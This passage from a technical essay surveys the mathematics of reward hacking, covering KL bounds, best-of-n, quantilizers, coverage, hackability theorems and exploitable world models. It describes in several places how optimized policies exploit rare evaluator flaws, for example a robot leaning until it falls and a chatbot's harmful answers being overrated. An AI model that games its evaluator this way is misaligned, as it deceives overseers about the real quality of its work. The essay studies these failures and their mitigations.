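Let ε be the probability that an output of the reference policy falls in some set A, such as the set of overrated outputs. To *condition* the policy on A means to discard every output outside A and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Each remaining output becomes 1/ε times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is exactly ln(1/ε) nats. Gozlan and Léonard (2010) use this identity in a proof about concentration in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*.

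For ε = 0.001, the smallest possible divergence for a policy that always stays inside A is 6.9 nats. A policy that lands in A half the time needs only 2.8 nats. The formula does not involve dimension or distance, and it holds for any reference distribution, concentrated or not. Length matters here only if it changes ε, whereas in the example of independent tokens, the number of changes needed to reach an error grew with the square root of the text's length. If every paragraph independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing something that makes the reward model overrate the whole answer, an answer of 100 paragraphs is overrated with probability 9.5%, and the minimum divergence needed to always produce an overrated answer falls to 2.4 nats.

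Training with a KL penalty moves a policy towards A in the same way. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the standard formula for the optimal policy under a penalty of weight β, which multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. If the overrated outputs score Δ more than all the others, and the others tie, the odds of an overrated output rise by a factor of e^(Δ/β). Starting from 1 to 999, the odds become even once Δ reaches 6.9β. With β at 0.1, this takes a lead of 0.69, at which a reward model predicts only that people would prefer the overrated answer two times out of three.

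Analyzing best-of-n doesn't require a formula for the new policy, because a batch of n independent draws contains at least one member of A with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Mroueh also proves, under a mild condition on how scores relate to outputs, that best-of-n has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier work often treated this bound as exact.

| Draws | Divergence at most (nats) | Chance of drawing an output with ε = 0.001 |
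|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 95% |

The last column is the chance that the batch contains an overrated output. Best-of-n is equally likely to return one only if every overrated output outscores every good one. Suppose instead that each draw has probability g of being a good output that outscores all the overrated ones. Best-of-n then returns an overrated output only if the batch contains at least one of them and none of these better-scoring good outputs. With g also at 0.001, the chance of this peaks at 25% after about 690 draws and falls to 5% by 3,000. With g at 0.01, it never exceeds 3.5%. In both cases, a long enough search brings the chance close to zero. A long search against a fixed evaluator is harmful only if overrated outputs dominate the very top of its ranking, and showing that such outputs exist, or that there are many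 of them, does not establish that they do.

The same arithmetic applies to successful searches. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, when the searcher can reliably check a pass/fail reward, best-of-n competes with an ideal policy after a number of draws proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. If one answer in a thousand is correct and δ is 5%, about 3,000 draws are enough. That many draws are also enough to find an overrated answer that is equally rare.

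### From nats to distance

Although a limit on KL divergence doesn't generally limit distance, it does for a Gaussian reference distribution. Imagine pairing random points from the reference with random points from the optimized distribution, in whichever way keeps the partners closest. The root-mean-square distance between partners is the *Wasserstein distance*, W₂. Talagrand proved that for a standard Gaussian

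W₂ ≤ √(2·KL).

Gozlan and Léonard reproduce Talagrand's short proof for one dimension and note that the inequality is sharp. Shifting the whole distribution by a distance a gives a divergence of a²/2 nats, which makes the two sides equal. Squared Euclidean distances add up across coordinates, and so do the divergences of independent coordinates, so the same inequality holds in higher dimensions. *A sharp symmetrized form of Talagrand's transport-entropy inequality for the Gaussian measure* (2018) states the higher-dimensional version.

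This inequality gives the same scale as the isoperimetric results. Conditioning on a set of measure ε produces a distribution with a KL divergence of ln(1/ε) nats from the original, so it moves points by at most √(2 ln(1/ε)) on average. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 3.7, while the isoperimetric inequality bounds the mean distance to the nearest member of the set at 3.1. The transport bound is larger partly because the pairing must spread points over the whole set instead of sending each to its nearest member. Both bounds grow in proportion to √ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. Neither depends on the dimension d, so both shrink relative to the length of a typical latent vector as d grows.

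The inequality even yields a concentration theorem, by an argument due to the mathematician Katalin Marton. Let A be an error region and B the set of points more than r away from it. Start with the reference distribution conditioned on A, transport it to the full distribution, and then transport that to the distribution conditioned on B. The total distance is at most

√(2 ln(1/μ(A))) + √(2 ln(1/μ(B))),

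where μ(A) and μ(B) are the measures of the two sets. But every point of A is more than r from every point of B, so r can't exceed this sum. If A has measure 1%, the set of points more than 6.1 away from it must also have measure below 1%. The exact figure for a Gaussian is 4.7. Mahloujifar and colleagues' two-step theorem has the same form, a sum of two square roots of logarithms.

A corresponding bound holds for text. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a single token has to change is at most √(KL/2). Over n independent tokens, the average number of changes is at most √(n·KL/2). With 1,000 tokens and a set of measure 1%, this bound is 48, the same mean distance that McDiarmid's inequality gave earlier.

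All of this requires a concentrated reference distribution. In the earlier collection of documents that is 99% English and 1% French, a policy conditioned on French is 4.6 nats from the reference, yet its outputs are hundreds of token changes from typical ones. So a policy can reach distant errors with a small divergence. Reaching nearby errors can also require a large divergence. The evaluator with a secret password of 20 tokens has an error within 20 changes of every text, but if the reference policy produces the password only as often as random guessing would, a policy that always produces it is about 216 nats from the reference. A theorem that puts errors close to every input therefore doesn't show that a policy with limited divergence will reach them, and such a policy may still reach errors when none are nearby.

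### How far a score can rise

The KL divergence from the reference policy needed to reach a set does not determine how much a search gains by reaching it. Mroueh bounds the gain for proxy scores that are *sub-Gaussian* under the reference policy, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average score then rises by at most σ√(2·KL), whatever the optimizer, so doubling this limit takes four times the divergence. For best-of-1,000 the limit is 3.4σ, and if the scores are exactly normal, the average gain is 3.2σ.

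A perfect evaluator would not do much better. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), if outputs' true values are normally distributed, no way of selecting among N draws can raise the average true value by more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or 3.7 for 1,000 draws. Extra search is therefore not worth the risk when the evaluator has a rare flaw. Going from 1,000 draws to 3,000 raises this limit by only about 0.3 standard deviations, while the chance of drawing a one-in-a-thousand overrated output rises from 63% to 95%.

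Mroueh's bound also applies to the error, meaning the proxy score minus the true value. If the error is sub-Gaussian with standard deviation σₓ, optimization can raise the average error by at most σₓ√(2·KL), even if large errors tend to occur on bad outputs. With σₓ at half a point and a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, the average error grows by at most 1.7 points. This limits the harm only loosely, since the true value can still fall.

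Two further results in the paper concern the true value directly. For best-of-n, if the proxy score is within e of the true value for every possible output, then replacing one with the other changes the bound on the gain by at most about 2e. This is of little use against rare flaws, because a single badly overrated output is enough to make e large. For training with a KL penalty, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to the divergence, at a rate δ. If the policy optimized for the proxy and the one optimized for the true value have the same divergence, the bound on the true gain becomes σ√(2·KL) − δ·KL. This bound rises until the divergence reaches σ²/(2δ²) and then falls, much like the curves in later experiments. Mroueh regards this as an explanation of those curves, but the proof assumes the growing overestimation rather than deriving it from the search.

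### When the tails of the error decide

The bound for sub-Gaussian errors does not hold if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy score into the true value plus an error and ask how quickly the probability of a large error falls as the size of the error grows. An error is *heavy-tailed* if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

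Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by about 1.5 with a divergence from the reference policy of 0.013 nats. A policy that produces an error above a million once in 10,000 outputs raises its average by about 150 with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. By producing larger errors more rarely, a policy can reach any average score with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Its true value barely changes, because it almost always gives ordinary answers. If the error were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing an error above 1,000 once in a thousand outputs would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

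Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates the result, since in the limit the optimized policy is no better than the reference policy but need not be worse. They claim only that a KL penalty doesn't rule this outcome out, not that training must lead to it. They find the same result for a searcher that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone.

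Light tails change the outcome if the error is also independent of the true value. The formula for KL-penalized training then splits into two factors, one for the true value and one for the error. The optimized policy's true values have the same distribution as if the evaluator had been perfect and β the same. The error uses up divergence without making the answers worse, and if there is no upper limit on true value, it keeps rising as β shrinks. (The printed theorem omits the independence condition, which the discussion around it includes.)

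Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores every output correctly except middling ones, with true values between −1 and 1, to which it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. An output has a true value above 10 with a probability of about 10⁻²³, whereas a middling output gets a score above 10 roughly once in a million. Nearly every output that scores above 10 is therefore middling. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because a middling output with a higher true value needs less noise to pass. Their point still stands, since the average true value never exceeds 1 however long the search runs, even though much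 better outputs exist and the evaluator scores them correctly.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores that the 7-billion-parameter Starling model gave to 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. So did a smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little evidence about errors rarer than about one in 10,000, so they also ran a gradient-guided search over tokens. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, not far above typical answers. This sequence was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it for 1% of its outputs would diverge from the reference by 13 nats, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting the best of Llama's answers raises the average score far more for the same divergence.

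In that result, a searcher free to type any tokens has found an overrated input, but a policy held near its reference gains practically nothing from the same sequence. If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed errors are harmless when independent of true value, the fall in true value that experiments have measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is that errors and true value are dependent, so that outputs with large errors tend to be bad. They acknowledge that stronger searches or other reward models might still reveal heavy tails.

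Bounding the scores removes heavy tails but not this dependence. An evaluator with scores from 0 to 1 can still give its highest score to a set of worthless outputs with probability one in a thousand, and conditioning on that set still takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence. Bounding can also create a new mismatch. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent scored on clipped returns has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

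### Limiting how much more likely any output becomes

Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can stay within a limit on it while making a few outputs vastly more likely. *Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, limit the ratio of new to old probability for every output. A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their original probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If overrated outputs have total probability ε in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most ε/q, even if they all rank at the top.

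With ε at 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer returns an overrated output at most 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is 2.3 nats, and a policy constrained only by that same KL limit could return an overrated output 43% of the time. Best-of-n offers similar protection when n is small because it makes no output more than n times as likely. Best-of-10 therefore also returns an overrated output at most 1% of the time. The quantilizer's bound rises to 100% when q falls to ε, and the best-of-n bound does so when n reaches 1/ε.

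The guarantee for probabilities also extends to costs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's theorem, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The table applies this bound to an evaluator that never underrates an output and overrates the base distribution's outputs by 0.01 on average. The proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

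| q | Average proxy score | Average overrating at most | True value at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The guaranteed true value is highest when q is about 0.03. Stronger selection raises the proxy score slowly, in line with Mroueh's bound, but the allowance for overrating grows as 1/q. The worst case in the last row occurs only if the overrating falls entirely on the highest-scoring outputs.

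*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better worst case than quantilization when the evaluator can overrate outputs without limit but can't underrate them by more than a fixed amount. If instead underrating is unlimited and overrating is limited, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-scoring action or imitating the base distribution. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

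A 0.1-quantilizer can make an output up to 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it gives no protection if that distribution often produces overrated outputs. *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption that it doesn't often produce them by supposing that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function, but not the mistakes the teacher frequently makes. This is plausible for human demonstrations of a familiar task, but harder to defend for a language model's outputs when nobody has checked how often the reward model overrates them. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, partly because the increases in probability multiply across decisions. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each of ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely.

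Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxy rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on the true reward in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation of the human demonstrations in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximated the intended distribution and learned it from a limited number of demonstrations.

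### Coverage, or how well the evaluator knows the outputs that search selects

Recent work on best-of-n starts from an evaluator's average accuracy instead of an assumed set of overrated outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by the mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs, which is the error that training a reward model can reduce. It pairs this with *coverage*, C, which is the average ratio of a target policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, over outputs from the target policy. A larger C means the reference policy covers the target's outputs less well. If the target is the reference policy conditioned on a set of measure ε, then C is 1/ε.

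These two numbers limit how wrong a policy's average score can be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over a policy's outputs is at most √C times the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the reference policy. Another of Mroueh's bounds implies that C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, for best-of-n. If an evaluator scores outputs from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square error of 0.02, the bound on the average error is about 0.05 for best-of-10 and 0.45 for best-of-1,000. The bound for best-of-1,000 is so large because an evaluator that accurate could still give full marks to worthless outputs in four of every 10,000 samples from the reference policy.

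Better algorithms can't remove this dependence altogether. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that selects outputs with such an evaluator, there is some case in which a target policy with coverage at most C outperforms it by at least √C/4 times the error. For C = 1,000 and an error of 0.02, this minimum shortfall is about 0.16, however many outputs the algorithm draws. The shortfall arises because averages over the reference policy contain too little information about outputs that policy rarely produces. This is a worst case, so a particular evaluator may still judge those outputs correctly.

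Best-of-n can match this limit only under a stricter condition on coverage and with a well-chosen n. Beyond a critical n, its true performance can decline. Huang and colleagues propose *InferenceTimePessimism*, which draws many outputs and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. It penalizes C instead of KL divergence, which ordinary training penalizes, so an output's probability grows linearly, not exponentially, with its score above a cutoff. After enough draws, drawing more doesn't raise the proxy score. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and later fell as n increased, while accuracy under the new method didn't fall.

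Other proposals stop the search early or add a different penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection for an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce true reward, and describes HedgeTune, a method for finding the best selection strength. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines versions of best-of-n with a penalty on either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein penalty limits distance, as the perturbation setting does, but the distance is from typical outputs rather than from one given input.

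Another option is to improve the evaluator on the outputs the search will reach. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) recalibrates a judge with a limited number of reliable labels before optimizing a policy against it. The loss from using the judge depends on the remaining calibration error and on how well the labelled outputs cover a path between the policy optimized for the judge and the policy optimized for the true reward. The calibration error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the penalty for poor coverage can be arbitrarily large if the labels come from the wrong outputs. The method therefore chooses a distribution of outputs to label that keeps this penalty small for every true reward the designers consider plausible. If a flaw affects one ordinary output in a thousand, 1,000 labels on ordinary outputs have a 37% chance of missing it. If the outputs are instead drawn from a distribution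 that produces the flaw a tenth of the time, 44 labels have a 99% chance of finding it.

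## Proofs that imperfect reward functions can be exploited

The calculations above assume that an evaluator overrates certain outputs. Several theorems make the weaker assumption that a proxy reward function differs from the true one, and establish when a policy can gain proxy score while losing true value. These theorems don't use a distance between inputs.

### Two rankings of the same policies

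Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward function rank in opposite orders. A proxy avoids this if it is *trivial*, giving every policy the same average score, or *equivalent*, ranking all the policies exactly as the true reward function does. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other proxy can avoid it if the policies include an *open set*, a region in which one can change a policy's probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the region. The set of all policies contains such a region.

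Suppose a policy can give three answers, A, B and C. Their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their proxy scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.

| Policy | Average true value | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A 55% of the time, C 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The mixture has a higher true value than B but a lower proxy score, so the proxy is hackable. If A scores 1 and C scores 0, B must score exactly 0.5 to avoid a reversal. With any other score, some mixture of A and C falls between B's true value and its proxy score.

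The general proof also relies on averages. Each policy in the example is a point in a triangle, and both averages change at a constant rate across it. Policies with the same true value form a line, and so do policies with the same proxy score. Where a line of the first kind crosses one of the second, a small step in some direction raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. The two kinds of line never cross only if the proxy is a constant plus a multiple of the true value. For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues replace the three probabilities with *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Average reward is linear in these counts too.

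Yet optimizing this proxy does no lasting harm. A is the best answer under both functions, and best-of-n picks the truly best answer in every batch. Training with a KL penalty moves probability towards answers with higher scores, which here also have higher true values, so the average true value only rises as the penalty weakens. Even the worst reversal lowers the true value by less than 0.1, because the proxy overrates B by 0.1 and does not overrate the other answers.

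Skalse and colleagues show that looking only at policies with nearly the best proxy score doesn't remove the reversals. But the reversals that remain can be tiny. A policy that gives A 98% of the time and B otherwise has a proxy score of 0.992 and a true value of 0.990. One that gives A 99.1% of the time and C otherwise gets 0.991 on both. The first policy is therefore better by 0.001 on the proxy and worse by 0.001 in true value.

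Skalse and colleagues write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first claim, but the three answers show that the second does not follow from it. They also acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that future work weigh each reversal by how likely optimization is to encounter it.

### Finite lists of policies

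The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same state. If the only policies are to always give A, always give B or always give C, the proxy above ranks all three correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward function and any finite list of policies, some proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward and still causes no reversal. One example here is a proxy that scores A as 1 and both B and C as 0, which removes the difference between B and C without reversing it.

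*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose every policy on the list is a different mixture of A and C. A proxy can then only rank them by their share of A, rank them in reverse or score them all equally, so no interesting unhackable proxy exists. The correction is minor, and most lists satisfy the condition.

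Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rewards below are in that order, and the last column gives the worst outcome among those with the highest proxy score.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Worst outcome of maximizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | kitchen dirty |
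| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | bedroom and kitchen dirty |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | all rooms clean |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | all rooms clean |

With true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning the kitchen is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning two rooms than for cleaning one. That makes the proxy hackable, even though maximizing it produces a clean house. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable when the rooms matter equally, yet maximizing it can leave the kitchen dirty. So hackability doesn't predict how well fully optimizing a proxy turns out.

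*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to that question. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. The proxy for A, B and C is not hackable by this definition, but an evaluator that is right about 999 outputs in 1,000 and gives its top score to a worthless one is hackable.

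### Learned world models

A policy can also exploit errors in a *world model*, a network that predicts which state follows each action so that a policy can train or plan on the predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if two policies rank in opposite orders under the model and in the real environment, given the same reward function.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because an action affects every later state and the average reward is therefore not linear in the model's probabilities. At each policy, the new proof compares the direction of fastest improvement (the gradient) in reality with the one in the model. Unless the two directions match, some small change to the policy improves it in the model and worsens it in reality. If they match throughout a small region, the two rankings of policies must agree everywhere, because the average reward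 is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. Every non-trivial, non-equivalent model is therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case.

For finite lists of policies, the paper finds no counterpart to the guarantee that an interesting unhackable proxy exists. Its counterexample has three policies: one earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it in only one of two states. Every possible world model ranks these policies correctly, so there is no interesting unexploitable model only because no model is exploitable.

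The paper also limits the size of reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any event at the next step. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) steps. A reversal in which both gaps exceed ε is impossible if the effective horizon is at most

½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

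For ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 1%, 33 steps when δ is 0.1% and 101 steps when δ is 0.01%. Improving the model a hundredfold therefore lengthens the horizon only about ninefold.

No horizon longer than this would be safe in general. Imagine a robot that earns a point per step until it falls off a ledge. The left path carries a 1% risk of falling at each step and the right path is safe, but the robot's model has them reversed. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe path is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so a robot that trusts the model loses exactly 1 point. It would lose more over a longer horizon.

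The definition ignores reversals in which the model's predictions for the two policies are nearly equal, so the true loss can exceed ε. But the proof shows that within the safe horizon, the model's prediction for each policy is off by at most ε, so the true loss from fully optimizing against the model is at most 2ε.

### Low average error and high regret

A low average error leaves room for large errors on rare outputs, as the results on coverage showed. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines when a low average error guarantees a good policy. A policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst. A training distribution is *safe* if optimizing any reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution yields a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

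A distribution that gives every possible output some probability is safe for a small enough ε. With 1,000 equally common answers, for example, an average error of 0.0001 adds up to 0.1 over all of them, so the true reward of the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.1 below the best possible. But ε must shrink with the probability of the rarest output. With the vocabulary from the password example, some texts of only 20 tokens have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴, and no amount of training could bring the average error down to that scale.

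For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to the outputs of some bad policy. Fluri and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Suppose such answers make up one training example in 10,000. A reward model could score them just above the best answers, when they deserve zero, and score everything else correctly. Its average error would be about 0.0001, but a policy that maximized its scores would always give the harmful answer. Adding more training examples in this style wouldn't necessarily help, because there are many other styles. If there are more than 100 styles of harmful answer, no distribution can give each of them 1% of its probability, so none is safe for an ε of 1%.

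A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. As a harmful answer becomes rarer under the reference policy, the share of training comparisons that would expose it falls in proportion to its probability, but the score lead it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically. Fluri and colleagues prove that data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

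These failures are all worst cases. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model that fits it well leads to a bad policy, even if training would never produce that model. The error-region theorem, by contrast, covers every classifier with a given error rate. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how much this mechanism contributes to the problems seen in practice.

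### Proxies that leave something out

Optimizing a proxy that omits something people care about can cause unlimited losses under certain conditions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. People's utility rises with every attribute, but the proxy includes only some of them, and physical limits force trade-offs between them. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy keeps taking resources from the omitted attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

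For example, suppose two attributes, x and y, can't sum to more than zero, and utility is (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ). The proxy is x alone.

| x (also the proxy score) | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146 |

Utility improves at first, then falls without limit. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the one before, while each lost unit of y takes away more. The theorem requires a similar condition, that any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If y couldn't go below −1, the robot would leave people no worse off than they were at the start.

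The paper's own example, a system that recommends online content, has such a floor. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none of them can be negative, the highest possible utility is 20, with each at 5. Optimizing a proxy made up of only ad revenue and engagement quality brings those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a utility of about 14.1. That is 29% below the maximum, and optimizing the proxy further can't increase the loss.

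Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, improving a suitable proxy also improves true utility. The theorem may not apply to reward models, and I doubt it does, because a reward model takes the whole answer as input and its score seldom leaves out an attribute completely. The qualities of an answer also don't always compete. For example, checking a fact may make an explanation both more accurate and clearer.

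Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from a shortage of information instead of an omitted attribute. They call a result catastrophic if its average true value is below a threshold V. The threshold lies between the near-zero value of maximizing an arbitrary reward function and the value of a policy that knows nothing. For an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

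D/p

bits of information about the true reward function. Here p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over environments. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q, where q is the average value of maximizing an arbitrary reward function plus half its standard deviation.

With V at 0.5 and q at 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million comparisons unless information also comes from elsewhere, such as a language model's pretraining text. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger amounts realistic, up to billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains software, but those figures depend on their estimates of D and p.

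The bound also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to known groups of outcomes with equal rewards. Their argument that p would remain tiny assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all within the agent's reach or all beyond it. If the agent can always reach some group, such as every outcome in which the power stays on, then p is 1 and the requirement falls to 2.3 bits.

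They have a positive result for weaker optimization. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some strength of KL-penalized optimization will beat the best policy chosen without that information. This holds as long as the best uninformed policies are not always equally good in reality.

### The claim that reward hacking is an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a broader claim. They argue that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. Their main proof uses four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

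- good work has several dimensions;
- the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work;
- the agent responds to the evaluation;
- the agent's effort is limited.

The result also assumes that the agent maximizes an objective that weights each dimension the evaluation covers by a mix of the evaluation's reward and the dimension's true importance. Each dimension outside the evaluation gets only a fraction, 1 − λ, of its true importance. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers one and rewards it at its true importance, and quality is the square root of effort. With λ at one half, the agent divides 100 units of effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total quality falls by 5%. This part of the proof is sound and adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees who neglect tasks that are hard to measure.

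The four axioms alone don't imply any distortion. An evaluator that reports only one number, the true total quality, has fewer dimensions than the work, yet an agent that maximizes this number divides its effort ideally. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by arguing that a single score can control only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the rest uncontrolled. But maximizing one number with limited effort determines the effort in every dimension, and their model defines the ideal in this way. Distortion depends on whether the score is wrong, which counting dimensions can't establish.

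The paper's claims that some distortion and some loss always occur also require the first bit of effort in each dimension to be extremely productive, a condition the paper treats as optional. Without this condition, it may be ideal to put all effort into the one dimension that the evaluation covers, and the agent will do that.

Wang and Huang propose an index to predict which dimensions will get too much effort. A covered dimension can get too little effort even when the evaluation rewards it above its true importance, contrary to their claim that it will always get too much. For example, three equally important dimensions might have rewards of 1.2, 5 and none, where 1 would match their importance. With λ at one half, the first gets 12% of the effort instead of the ideal third, because the second draws effort away from it.

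Wang and Huang also claim that the problem grows without limit as agents acquire more tools, because every pair of tools adds a new way to go wrong. Given their assumptions about costs, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers does shrink towards zero. They infer from this that distortion increases, citing their main proposition, but the proposition doesn't include this inference and the two-dimension example contradicts it. If the number of equally important dimensions rises from 2 to 100 while the evaluation still covers one, the loss falls from 5% to 0.5%. Nearly all the dimensions are then equally neglected, so the agent divides its effort among them almost ideally. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

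### What the theorems establish about the size of the loss

The theorems about reversals apply to almost every imperfect proxy but don't give a minimum loss. The theorems that prove a large loss either need stronger assumptions or apply only to the worst reward model that fits the data.

| Result | What it covers | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | every non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy | no minimum; a reversal exists |
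| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, reversals | every non-trivial, non-equivalent world model | no minimum; a reversal exists |
| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, safe horizon | every world model within δ of reality | at most 2ε |
| Fluri and colleagues, safe data | every reward model with a small enough error | below the chosen limit |
| Fluri and colleagues, unsafe data | at least one reward model with a low average error | at least the chosen limit |
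| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | every proxy that omits an attribute, if attributes compete | unlimited if an omitted attribute can fall without limit |
| Marklund and colleagues | every proxy with too little information, if rewards are independent | enough to push average value below the threshold |
| Wang and Huang | evaluations that ignore a dimension, in their model of effort | above zero, with no minimum |

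## Experiments that optimize a policy against a learned reward model

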